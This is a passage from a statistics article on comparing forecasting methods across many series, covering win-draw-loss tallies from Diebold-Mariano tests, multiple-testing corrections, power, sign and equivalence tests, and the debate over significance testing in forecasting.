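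The calculation needs two-sided p-values. In a one-sided test of whether A is better, series on which B is better have p-values near 1, which the formula would count as evidence of equality. To convert a one-sided p-value to a two-sided one, a researcher can double the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Leaving out series with identical forecasts also makes sense, because they cannot produce false wins.

Storey's estimate tends to be too high, because some real differences also produce large p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, show that this bias can be large when the tests have little power. In simulations with realistic lengths of fund history, the method misclassified about 65% of funds with a true alpha of +2% or −2% a year as having zero alpha. Longer histories reduced the bias slowly, and adding more funds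 did not reduce it.

The inflation example shows the same bias. A was truly better on all 1,000 series, so the true share of nulls is zero. But about 325 of the p-values would be above 0.5, so the estimated share would be 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the estimate only to 0.61. Subtracting 0.65 × 25, or about 16, from both the wins and the losses would leave roughly 152 wins and minus 15 losses, and a negative count is a sign that the estimated share is too high.

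Replying to the criticism, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) extended the fund data from 2006 to 2018, and the misclassification rate for an alpha of 2% fell to 32%. They agree that researchers need to examine the method carefully when samples are small.

Overestimating the share of series with no real difference has a limited effect on the tally of wins and losses. With 1,000 series and a correct 5% test, the subtraction can hardly exceed 25 a side. A test with the wrong size can distort the tally more. In the earlier example of 1,000 series with no real differences, a test whose standard errors are too small might reject 15% of the time. Its p-values then bunch near zero, so only about 38% are above 0.5, and the estimated share is 0.76 instead of 1. The adjustment subtracts 19 from each side and leaves 56 false wins and 56 false losses.

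### Corrections for multiple tests

The luck adjustment estimates how many wins are false, but not which ones. A multiple-testing correction requires stronger evidence before a series counts as a win or loss, so some wins and losses become draws.

Such a correction can control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection in the whole collection. With 1,000 independent true nulls and no correction, a false rejection is almost certain. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by *N*. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is sometimes more powerful. Aickin and Gensler (1996) recommend it in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$,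 the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on. When a p-value first exceeds its threshold, that series and all those with larger p-values become draws.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict target, the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections. Their procedure finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha i/N$, then rejects the null hypothesis for the series with the *i* smallest p-values.

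In the ten-series example, the smallest p-value, 0.003, is a win for A and is below both methods' limit of 0.005. The next, 0.008, is a loss for A. It is above Holm's limit of 0.0056 but below Benjamini and Hochberg's limit of 0.01.

| Correction at 5% | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Holm | 1 | 9 | 0 |

With 1,000 series, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00005, or a statistic beyond about 4.06 on the normal scale, before it counts any win or loss. In the inflation example, this would reduce the expected 170 wins to about one, although A is better on every series. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would usually leave only a few. Both corrections remove most false wins, but they can also remove nearly all the true ones.

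The choice between them depends on the consequences of an error. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that familywise control matters when one false rejection would make the overall conclusion wrong. They contrast this with a medical trial that compares two treatments on many outcomes, where one treatment may still be better overall even if one of the significant differences is false. In their example, a heart attack trial, nine of 15 outcomes have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction keeps three of the nine, while their own procedure keeps those three and a reduction in deaths.

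A win-draw-loss tally is usually closer to the medical trial, since one false win in a hundred hardly matters. But a false discovery rate of 5% applies to wins and losses together. With 100 wins and 10 losses, we would expect up to 5.5 false results. If these were split evenly between wins and losses, less than 3% of the wins but more than a quarter of the losses would be false.

Some forecasting studies correct for running multiple tests. Chen and Kawashima (2025), in *Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha*, applied Holm's method to Diebold-Mariano tests that compared a Transformer, a type of neural network, with six other models on the prices of five stocks. The Transformer was significantly better than five of the models at the 1% level, but it did not differ significantly from the sixth, which was also based on a Transformer.

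### Two significant results in ten tests

A small number of significant results could arise by chance alone. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, evaluated 11 neural models, six of them pretrained, on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta shares. The benchmark forecast zero return every day. They report ten one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests, two for each stock, of whether a model was more accurate than the benchmark. Two tests were significant at the 5% level, one for Chronos on Amazon and one for Moirai-2.0 on Google. Both models were pretrained, and both tests had a p-value of 0.0421.

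If every model performed exactly as well as the benchmark and the tests were independent, two or more of the ten tests would be significant 8.6% of the time. Neither result remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires the second smallest to be at most 0.01. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin did not correct the p-values, but they describe the two results as exploratory and conclude that reliable improvements over the benchmark are rare.

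There were also more chances to get a significant result than the number of tests suggests, because one of the two models tested for each stock was chosen for having the lowest error on the same test data. If 11 models were all as accurate as the benchmark and their results were independent, at least one of their p-values would be below 0.05 about 43% of the time. Forecasts of the same stock are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but a p-value of 0.0421 for a model chosen this way is still weaker evidence than it appears.

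Because the tests were one-sided, the paper reports the other eight results only as failures to show an improvement. Four of the eight p-values are above 0.95, so the benchmark was significantly better in a one-sided 5% test in the opposite direction. One-sided tests in both directions give the models two wins, four draws and four losses, while two-sided tests at 5% give them no wins, six draws and four losses. Two of those losses, for the pretrained model TimesFM-2.5 on Apple and JPMorgan, had reported p-values of 0.9999 and would remain significant after either correction. The evidence that some models were worse than a forecast of zero is therefore stronger than the evidence that any were better.

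### When series share the same shocks

An expected count of 25 false wins is an average over many possible collections, and a single collection can have many more or fewer. Let *q* be the probability of a false win on one series, here 0.025, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the win indicators, which equal 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the number of false wins is

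$$\sqrt{N\,q(1-q)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

If the tests are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 5, so a count above 40 would be very unusual. If the correlation between tests is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 35.

If the test statistics are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.05 between win indicators corresponds to about 0.23 between the statistics. A correlation this strong is plausible for sales of related products or prices in neighbouring markets, where one recession or cold winter can favour the same method on many series. If a single common shock caused all the correlation, half of such collections of series would have fewer than 13 false wins, but about 4% would have more than 100.

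If the tests are independent, the percentage of false wins approaches 2.5% as *N* grows. But if the correlation between tests is 0.05, the standard deviation of that percentage never falls below 3.5 percentage points, however many series there are.

Correlation also undermines the binomial test, or sign test, which is the usual test of whether A's lead is significant. It excludes the draws and treats the remaining results as independent, with wins and losses equally likely. With 120 wins and 60 losses, the lead is 60 and its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is $\sqrt{180}$, or 13.4, so the p-value is about 0.00001. But if the directions of the 180 results have an average correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is 42 and the p-value is about 16%. An average correlation of just 0.024 would raise the p-value above 5%.

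False results can be much more strongly correlated than the test statistics themselves. When the test statistics have a correlation of 0.23, two series that are both significant by chance will favour the same method about 94% of the time, so their results are far from independent.

In very large collections, even a tiny correlation between series can affect the result. The feature-based method's lead on monthly M4 data was about 290 series, out of roughly 21,600 that were not draws. If the series were independent, this lead would be barely significant at the 5% level. An average correlation of 0.0001 between the wins and losses on different series would reduce it to about 1.1 standard deviations. M4 series come from many fields and periods, so most pairs may be unrelated, but the binomial test is reliable here only if the average correlation is almost exactly zero.

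Correlation between funds' unexplained returns also makes the luck adjustment less precise. Barras and colleagues found an average pairwise correlation of 0.08 and considered this low enough to ignore. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou used a more detailed pattern of correlation estimated from the fund data. In their baseline case, the intervals for the estimated shares became 4.6 to 7.5 times wider than with independent funds. The estimated share of funds with zero alpha exceeded 90% in more than a quarter of the simulated samples, although the true share was 75%.

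Holm's method controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou note that a later version covers arbitrary dependence but is overly conservative. For 1,000 series, that version divides every limit by about 7.5, which produces still more draws.

When all the series cover the same dates, a researcher can estimate the effect of dependence directly. The researcher first subtracts each series' mean differential, so that the null hypothesis is true for every series. The researcher then resamples blocks of dates, using the same dates for every series, reruns all the tests and counts the wins and losses. Repeating the resampling and tests many times shows how large a lead can arise by chance when the series share shocks.

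### Significant results that favour the worse method

So far, a false win has meant a win on a series where the two methods are equally accurate. A test can also get the sign of a real difference wrong, so that the worse method wins. This is common when differences are small and series are short, but rare when power is high. Barras and colleagues ignore these errors because in their example a skilled fund would almost never have a significantly negative result.

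Suppose A's true advantage is 0.02 standard deviations of the loss differential on every series, and each series has 24 independent test points. The test statistic then has a mean of 0.02 × √24, or about 0.1. It exceeds 1.96 with probability 3.1% and falls below −1.96 with probability 2.0%, so about 39% of the significant results favour B, the worse method. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 such series and for larger advantages.

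| A's true advantage, in standard deviations | Wins | Losses | Share of significant results favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 43 | 14 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 71 | 7 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 164 | 2 | 1% |

Neither multiple-testing correction is designed to control these errors. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy is false on every series in the table, so rejecting it counts as correct even when the researcher names the wrong winner.

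The calculation assumes a normally distributed statistic, but when the losses are very uneven, wrong-sign results can outnumber correct ones. In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) simulated forecasts of Value-at-Risk, the threshold that daily returns should fall below on only a stated percentage of days. One method used the true distribution of returns, which has frequent extreme values. The other wrongly assumed a normal distribution and so underestimated the risk of large losses. The table shows how often a two-sided 5% test favoured each method when the stated percentage was 1%.

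| Simulated returns | Significant result favours | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | True method | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Constant volatility | Wrong method | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Changing volatility | True method | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| Changing volatility | Wrong method | 10.1% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

As with forecast ranges that are too narrow, the less cautious method has the lower loss on ordinary days and is penalized only on the rare bad ones. In 251 days, returns should fall below a correct 1% threshold only two or three times. A sample with too few bad days also makes the loss differentials look less variable than they are, which shrinks the standard error and makes the wrong result more likely to appear significant.

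The problem almost disappears at a threshold of 10% of days, where bad days are common enough to count. With 251 days and changing volatility, the test favoured the true method in 26.9% of samples and the wrong one in 0.1%.

Across 1,000 series with changing volatility, 251 days each and a 1% threshold, the true method could have about 5 wins and 101 losses on average. The luck adjustment would not correct this, because it subtracts 25 from each side on the assumption that chance gives both methods the same number of wins. The true method would still have 76 losses.

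## What does a draw mean, and what happens when most series are drawn?

A draw means only that the test did not reject equal accuracy. The two methods may be equally accurate on that series, or one may be better and the series too short to show it. Draws made up 66% of the results in Li and colleagues' quarterly comparison and 97% in Qi and colleagues' comparison of the first two yearly steps. To interpret a tally with so many draws, a reader needs to know how often the test would have detected a real difference.

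### How power depends on the number of test points

Suppose A is better on every series, and write $\delta$ for its true advantage divided by the standard deviation of the loss differentials. If the differentials are independent and *T* is not too small, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is approximately normal with mean $\delta\sqrt{T}$ and standard deviation 1. At the 5% level, the probabilities of a win and a loss are then

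$$P(\text{win})=\Phi(\delta\sqrt{T}-1.96),\qquad P(\text{loss})=\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{T}-1.96)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table uses $\delta=0.2$, the same advantage as in the inflation example.

| Test points per series | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.4% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 29.3% | 70.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
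| 200 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| 400 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

A's true advantage is the same in every row, so the draws become rarer only because the series get longer.

An 80% chance of a win requires $\delta\sqrt{T}$ to be about 2.80, so *T* must be about $7.85/\delta^2$. That is 196 test points for an advantage of 0.2, and 785 (65 years of monthly data) for an advantage of 0.1. Autocorrelation raises these numbers. If the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, 100 test points are equivalent to about 33 uncorrelated ones, and the chance of a win at $\delta=0.2$ falls from 52% to 21%.

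Forecasters usually think about error reductions rather than standard deviations. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of error series with equal variances and recorded how large the ratio of their mean squared errors must be to count as significant. His one-sided 5% test used the distribution of this ratio instead of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. The table shows some of his results for normally distributed errors.

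| Correlation between the methods' errors | Autocorrelation of each method's errors | *T* = 10 | *T* = 20 | *T* = 40 | *T* = 80 | *T* = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically needs more than 100 test points to be significant. With 20 test points, slightly more than a monthly M4 series has, the worse method's mean squared error must be at least 41% higher for the difference to be significant, even when the two methods' errors are closely correlated and not autocorrelated. Many draws on M4 data could therefore be cases where the methods differ by enough to matter to a forecaster.

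The number of losses can help interpret the draws. For 1,000 series with 24 test points each, the first row of the power table implies about 164 wins, 835 draws and two losses. If those 835 draws came from series on which the methods were equally accurate, a correct 5% test would also have produced about 22 false losses. Two is far fewer than that, so A must be better on many of the drawn series. This reasoning fails if the test has the wrong size or if the series share strong common shocks.

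### Why more series can make the verdict worse

Researchers who combine the results of many studies, in medicine or education for example, face the same problem. One simple approach is vote counting, which Viechtbauer (2016) describes as sorting studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, then declaring the largest group the winner. Coryn and Hobson (2013), in *Vote Counting, The Sign Test, Power, Publication Bias, and Outliers*, point out that small studies can miss even substantial effects.

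Adding more studies can make this problem worse, as Hedges and Olkin showed in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980). Suppose a reviewer accepts that an effect exists only if more than a certain share of studies find it significant. As the number of studies grows, the share of significant results approaches the power of the tests. If the power is below the required share, the probability of detecting a real effect falls towards zero.

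The same applies to a collection of time series. Suppose A is better by 0.2 standard deviations on every series, and a researcher declares A better only if it wins on more than half of them. The test's power on each series is 43% with 80 test points and 52% with 100. The table shows the probability that A is declared better, assuming the series are independent.

| Number of series | 80 test points each | 100 test points each |
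|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 52% |
| 5 | 37% | 53% |
| 25 | 25% | 56% |
| 101 | 8% | 63% |
| 1,001 | below 0.01% | 84% |

With 1,001 series, the rule almost always fails in one column and usually succeeds in the other, even though the evidence and the methods are almost the same in both.

Stricter rules for declaring one model better need still more power. Some electricity price studies use heat maps to highlight models that are significantly better in all 24 hours of the day. If the hours were independent, a model that is truly better in every hour, with 90% power in each, would be significantly better in all 24 only 8% of the time. The hours are correlated, which makes this result more likely, but its absence is still weak evidence that the model is worse at some hour.

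The failure comes from counting draws against A. Comparing wins with losses and ignoring draws avoids it, because a better method is more likely to win than to lose even when power is low. With 24 test points per series, A wins on 16.4% of series and loses on 0.2%. The probability that A has more wins than losses is about 83% with ten independent series and 99% with 25, and it approaches 100% as the number of series grows.

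This argument assumes that when the test rejects, it is more likely to favour the better method than the worse one. That assumption failed in Bauer's simulations of financial risk forecasts, where the worse method won more often in short samples. In such cases, adding more series would make the wrong verdict more certain.

### Demšar's objection to counting only significant wins

Comparing wins with losses still discards the drawn series. Janez Demšar objects to this in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). His paper is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, but the argument applies equally to forecasts. Researchers who count only significant results want to exclude lucky wins, but a significance test cannot separate these from real ones, since a real win can have a p-value of 0.06 and a lucky win can have a p-value of 0.04.

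In his example, one method does better than the other on all 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Each result alone could be chance, but it is practically impossible for one of two equally good methods to do better in all 1,000 independent trials by chance. A tally of significant results would still show no wins, no losses and 1,000 draws.

Demšar describes the sign test on all raw wins as the simplest alternative. If neither method has an edge, each should have the lower average loss on about half the series. With *W* raw wins for A among *N* independent series, the statistic is

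$$z=\frac{W-N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2}$$

and values beyond 1.96 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. For 1,000 series, this requires at least 531 raw wins. When two methods tie exactly, Demšar splits the ties evenly between them, because a tie is evidence of equality.

The sign test can be much more powerful than a tally of significant results. Suppose there are 20 series, each with 24 test points, and A is better by 0.2 standard deviations on all of them. A has an 84% chance of the lower average loss on any one series. To pass the sign test, A needs 15 raw wins out of 20, which happens in about 91% of collections. If the researcher first discards the draws, too few results remain for the formula to be reliable. With exact binomial probabilities instead, A nearly always needs at least six significant wins and no losses, which happens in only about 9% of collections.

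### What the sign test loses

The sign test gives equal weight to a series where A is barely ahead after eight noisy test points and a series where A is far ahead after 400. This is harmless if A has a similar small advantage on every series, but the test can miss an advantage confined to a few series.

In an example with 100 series, A is so much better on 20 that it is certain to win them, and the methods are equal on the other 80. A's expected number of raw wins is 20 plus half of 80, or 60. A needs 60 wins for significance in the sign test, and it reaches that number only about 54% of the time because the 80 uninformative series add noise to the count. When only significant results are counted, most of those 80 series become draws. The expected result is then 22 wins and two losses, for which a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.00004. Demšar's objection is therefore strongest when the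 advantage is small and widespread.

For comparing two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. It ranks the differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks for the series on which each method is better, and compares the two sums. A teaching note from the Norwegian university NTNU applies both this test and the sign test to two algorithms on eight datasets. The differences in error are 2, 5, −2, −1, 4, −2, 3 and 7, where positive values favour the second algorithm. The second algorithm is better on five of the eight datasets, and the sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.36.

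But the three negative differences are all small, and their ranks add up to only 7 of a possible 36. The note calls this significant because it uses a critical value of 8, but the exact one-sided p-value is 7.4%, which narrowly misses the 5% level. This is still much stronger evidence than the sign test gives for the same eight numbers. For forecasts, the researcher must first put the losses on a common scale, because otherwise the series with the largest units will get the highest ranks.

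The sign test's null hypothesis is that each method is equally likely to have the lower average loss on a series. Neither test checks whether the expected losses are equal. A method with slightly lower losses most of the time and occasional enormous ones can easily come out ahead on the sign test even though its expected loss is higher. Both tests also assume that the series are independent, so shared shocks can make their p-values far too small.

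### How to show that two methods are equally accurate

No test can prove that two methods have exactly the same expected loss, because any finite sample is also compatible with a tiny difference. But a researcher can show that the difference is too small to matter. This requires a margin, *m*, which should be the largest difference in loss that the researcher would ignore in practice. The researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

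An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least *m*, in one direction or the other. The researcher runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an advantage of *m* or more for A and one against the same advantage for B. If both reject, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the mean differential lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$:

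$$-m<\bar d-1.645\,\widehat{se}\quad\text{and}\quad \bar d+1.645\,\widehat{se}<m$$

Here $\widehat{se}$ is the standard error from the Diebold-Mariano test. With few test points, a critical value from Student's *t* distribution should replace 1.645.

Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.2 standard deviations of the differentials, and A's observed advantage is 0.05 standard deviations on each of two series. The first series has 24 test points and an interval from −0.29 to 0.39. The second has 400 test points and an interval from −0.03 to 0.13. The usual tally counts both as draws, but only the second shows equivalence. The first is compatible with a considerable advantage for either method.

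Showing equivalence takes as much data as showing a difference. With this margin and independent differentials, a series needs at least 68 test points even if the observed difference is zero. It needs about 214 for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the methods are truly equal. M4 monthly series have 18 test values each, so none could pass. A tally that separated equivalent series from undecided ones would put nearly all of that collection's draws in the undecided group.

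The same series can count as both a win and an equivalence. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.15, A is significantly better, but by less than the margin. This is common on long series, where the test can detect differences too small to matter.

Bayesian methods instead start with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities and update it with the data, so their results are probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends them over significance tests for comparing algorithms and cites Bayesian versions of the sign and Wilcoxon tests. Later, the statistician Alessio Benavoli and his co-authors, including Demšar, combined these tests with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences around zero that the researcher treats as negligible.

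The Bayesian sign test counts a series for A if A is better by more than the margin, for B if B is better by more than the margin, and as equivalent if the difference is within the margin. Suppose 100 independent series split into 45 for A, 15 for B and 40 equivalent. If the starting distribution has little influence, there is about a 71% probability that A's group is the largest in the wider population of series, and about a 29% probability that the equivalent group is. A researcher could rule out B's group as the largest, but would need more series to choose between the other two.

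The groups are based on observed differences, which are noisy on short series. Two equally accurate methods can differ by more than the margin in a sample of eight values, and when one method is really better, the observed difference can still fall inside the region by chance. The test therefore helps to compare methods over the collection, but a difference inside the region does not necessarily mean the methods are equivalent on that series.

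### Should a significance test decide which method to use?

Many forecasters keep a simple method unless a more complex one is significantly better, so they choose the simple method after a draw. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that this is a misuse of testing, because the forecaster has to choose some method and has no reason to favour the simple one. He adds that the extra cost of running a complex model is usually small, and that the directors of forecasting institutes may even prefer one for the sake of reputation.

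Second, Kunst argues that the null hypothesis is implausible from the start. Any two economic models are crude approximations of a much more complex economy, so their expected losses would be exactly equal only by coincidence. Third, he argues that comparing forecast errors is already a way to choose between models. A complex model with poorly estimated coefficients forecasts badly and loses the comparison, so the comparison already penalizes complexity and the test adds a second penalty.

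The choice of default can have a large effect. In the earlier example of a series with 24 test points, where A is better by 0.2 standard deviations, picking the method with the lower average loss selects A 84% of the time. Keeping B unless A is significantly better selects A only 16% of the time, and making A the default under the same test raises that to 99.8%.

Kunst simulated series from an ARMA model, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock. One method forecast with an autoregression, which uses only the previous value, and the other with a moving-average model, which uses only the previous shock. Each estimate used 100 observations, and each test used ten one-step forecasts. On average, across all the coefficients he considered, the test gave no decision in about 90% of cases. Ten forecasts would leave most tests undecided, so this figure partly reflects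 low power, although Kunst says he objects to the concept of the test rather than its power.

His other results are less clearly against testing. When he used the test to choose a model for the next forecast, with the autoregression as the default, the forecasts were generally more accurate than when he chose the model with the lower error. The autoregression was the most robust of the models, so a rule that favoured it did well. When he made the moving-average model the default, using the test made forecasts worse for series with strong autoregressive dependence.

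Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, examined the rule more systematically. They simulated series of 100 and 200 values and compared an autoregression with an ARMA model on forecasts of the second half of each series. One rule selected the model with the lower mean squared error, while the other kept the autoregression unless the ARMA model was significantly better at the 5% level. They then compared the two rules' choices on the final value of each series, which neither rule had used. The table shows the effect of adding the test.

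| Source of the simulated series | 100 values | 200 values |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA model with one lag of each kind | Worse in nearly all settings | Worse or equal in nearly all settings |
| ARMA model with two lags of each kind, 48 settings | Better in 34, worse in 10 | Better in 25, worse in 12 |
| Nonlinear model of US output growth, 1,000 series | Better on 123, worse on 122 | Better on 106, worse on 118 |
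| Model of UK inflation, mean squared error | Rose from 0.178 to 0.187 | Rose from 0.180 to 0.182 |

In the first design, the test helped mainly when the autoregression was the true model. In the third, the two rules chose the same forecast for about three quarters of the series. Costantini and Kunst write that with 100 values the test helped "as much as tossing a coin".

The UK inflation result did not hold in later simulations. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) reports new simulations based on the same inflation model, in which adding the test lowered the mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 values and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200. The likely reason is that the rule with the test is biased towards the autoregression, whose performance relative to the ARMA model had changed. With 100 values, the autoregression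 had the higher error in 2011 (0.189 against 0.179) but the lower error in 2018 (0.174 against 0.197).

The 2018 paper also compares the usual 5% level with other ways of choosing a model. In large samples, using the Akaike information criterion to choose between two models that differ by one parameter is equivalent to a test at a level of about 16%. In the paper's simplest design, choosing the model with the lower forecast error worked much like a test at about 20%. A 5% test is considerably stricter than either.

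*Selecting a model for forecasting* studies the related decision of which predictors to include in a single model, and finds that a predictor is worth keeping if its noncentrality, roughly the expected size of its *t*-statistic, is above 1. A 5% test would keep a predictor at that threshold only about 17% of the time, so this result also supports using a looser significance level.

*On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2021) reports some gains in accuracy from testing in short samples, especially with the Diebold-Mariano test using simulated critical values and a test by Clark and McCracken for nested models. But the evidence against testing was stronger overall, and choosing the model with the lower error without a test did best in many cases.

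### The dispute over significance tests in research

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argues that researchers should stop using significance tests to decide what to claim about a method. He says that even correct tests lead readers to ignore useful findings from small samples and distract researchers from the size of an improvement. He cites a simulation by Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton in which always correcting judgmental forecasts for bias gave more accurate forecasts than correcting them only after a significant test result.

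Armstrong's main example is a dispute about the M3 competition. Its organisers had concluded that combining three forecasting methods was worthwhile, because the combination's error was 4.7% lower than that of a typical component. Alex Koning and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2005 and wrote that the combination's statistical superiority had not been proven. Armstrong feared that practitioners would conclude that combining does not help. He collected 30 earlier comparisons, and combining reduced error relative to the typical component in all of them, by 12.5% on average. Some of these comparisons had small samples, so a count of significant results might have discarded them.

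The example is a weaker argument against significance tests in general, because the two sides tested different claims. As Armstrong explains, Koning and colleagues asked whether the combination beat the best of its components, which is much harder than beating a typical one. A significance test against the typical component would have addressed the original claim. Armstrong's 30 comparisons still show how consistent evidence from many small samples can support a conclusion that few of the samples could support alone.

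Defenders of testing worry about the opposite mistake. Koning and colleagues argued that without rigorous tests, researchers may draw wrong conclusions from average errors. Robert Fildes and Herman Stekler wrote in 2002 that any difference from a benchmark "should be tested for statistical significance". Diebold and Mariano had proposed their test because almost none of the thousands of published comparisons included any attempt to measure sampling uncertainty.

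Armstrong's article drew three commentaries. In his reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), he reports that all three commentators agreed that researchers often misuse tests and that readers misinterpret them. Two of the three rejected his claim that tests are unnecessary even when used properly. In Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*, he explained that about two years earlier he himself had still thought tests were useful in some limited situations.

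The simulations by Kunst and Costantini do not settle this second dispute, because they measure the accuracy of the next forecast. A forecaster who can use either method at the same cost loses little by picking the one with the lower error, even if its lead is partly luck. When a researcher publishes a claim that a new method is better, many others may adopt it, and they have good reason to ask whether luck could explain the result. A company that would have to retrain staff or rebuild software to switch methods should compare the expected gain with the cost, which a 5% significance level does not measure.

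When Kunst averaged errors over 1,000 simulated series, it was clear which model was better, but tests on single series were mostly inconclusive. He therefore expects that comparing errors directly across many comparable economies, and then averaging or summarising the results, would lead to better decisions than a more sophisticated test on one economy. A researcher with a large collection of series already has the data to do this, even if every series on its own is a draw.

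## Can the method with more wins be the worse choice?

Yes, and this can happen even when every test result is correct. Suppose A and B forecast 100 series, and we scale the losses so that B's average loss is 1 on each. A's loss is 1% lower on 60 series, equal on 30 and 50% higher on ten. If the tests identify every difference correctly, the tally is 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses. But A's average loss over the collection is

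$$0.60\times 0.99+0.30\times 1+0.10\times 1.50=1.044$$

which is 4.4% higher than B's. To break even, A would need an advantage of 8.3% instead of 1% on each of the 60 series it wins.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

Win counts and average errors can also favour different methods on real data. *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting* (Riba, Malan and Mudimu, 2023) compares five statistical methods with five machine learning methods on 300 M4 series. A statistical method had the lowest error on 52% of the series, but the machine learning group had the lower average percentage error, 6.88% against 8.21%. Both averages use the best method from each group on each series, chosen after the results were known, so a forecaster choosing in advance could not expect to match them.

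The disagreement is smaller in a comparison of individual methods. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025), in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*, ranked 15 methods on each of M4's 48,000 monthly series. Weighted GCosSim, a way of training a neural network, had the second-best average rank but only the fifth-lowest mean error (1.265, against the leader's 1.256). Ranks, like wins, ignore how large the differences are. In the quarterly comparison by Li and colleagues, the subsampling variant likewise had more losses than wins but a slightly lower mean error.

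A user might still prefer A in the 60-30-10 example. If a contest pays whoever has the closer forecast, whatever the margin, A is the better entry. If the ten bad series share a recognisable feature, such as many zeros, the forecaster can use B on those and A on the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.994. And if the ten large losses come from recording errors in the data, they are weak evidence of how well A will forecast in future.

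Another reason to trust counts is that a few extreme series can dominate an average. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe a reanalysis of the first M competition in which five of the 1,001 series largely determined the methods' rankings by root mean squared error, because the errors were not scaled.

Armstrong and Collopy then tested how reliable different measures were. They split annual and quarterly series into small groups, ranked up to 13 methods within each group, and checked whether the rankings agreed across groups. The most reliable measure was Percent Better, the share of forecasts on which a method is more accurate than the naive forecast. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 between groups, compared with 0.50 for the mean absolute percentage error and 0.20 for root mean squared error. For annual forecasts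 one year ahead, they calculated that it would take 170 series for root mean squared error to be as reliable as Percent Better is with 18.

But a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Armstrong and Collopy averaged the rankings from their six measures into a consensus ranking. Percent Better had a correlation of only 0.69 with this consensus, compared with 0.90 for the mean absolute percentage error. They think this is probably because Percent Better ignores the size of the errors. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) leave measures like Percent Better out of their comparisons in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* for the same reason.

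### Why a steady gain wins more easily than a large one

The Diebold-Mariano statistic depends on both the size and the consistency of an advantage. Without autocorrelation, it is $\sqrt{T}$ times the ratio of the mean loss differential to its standard deviation. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* points out that this ratio is the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average return with volatility.

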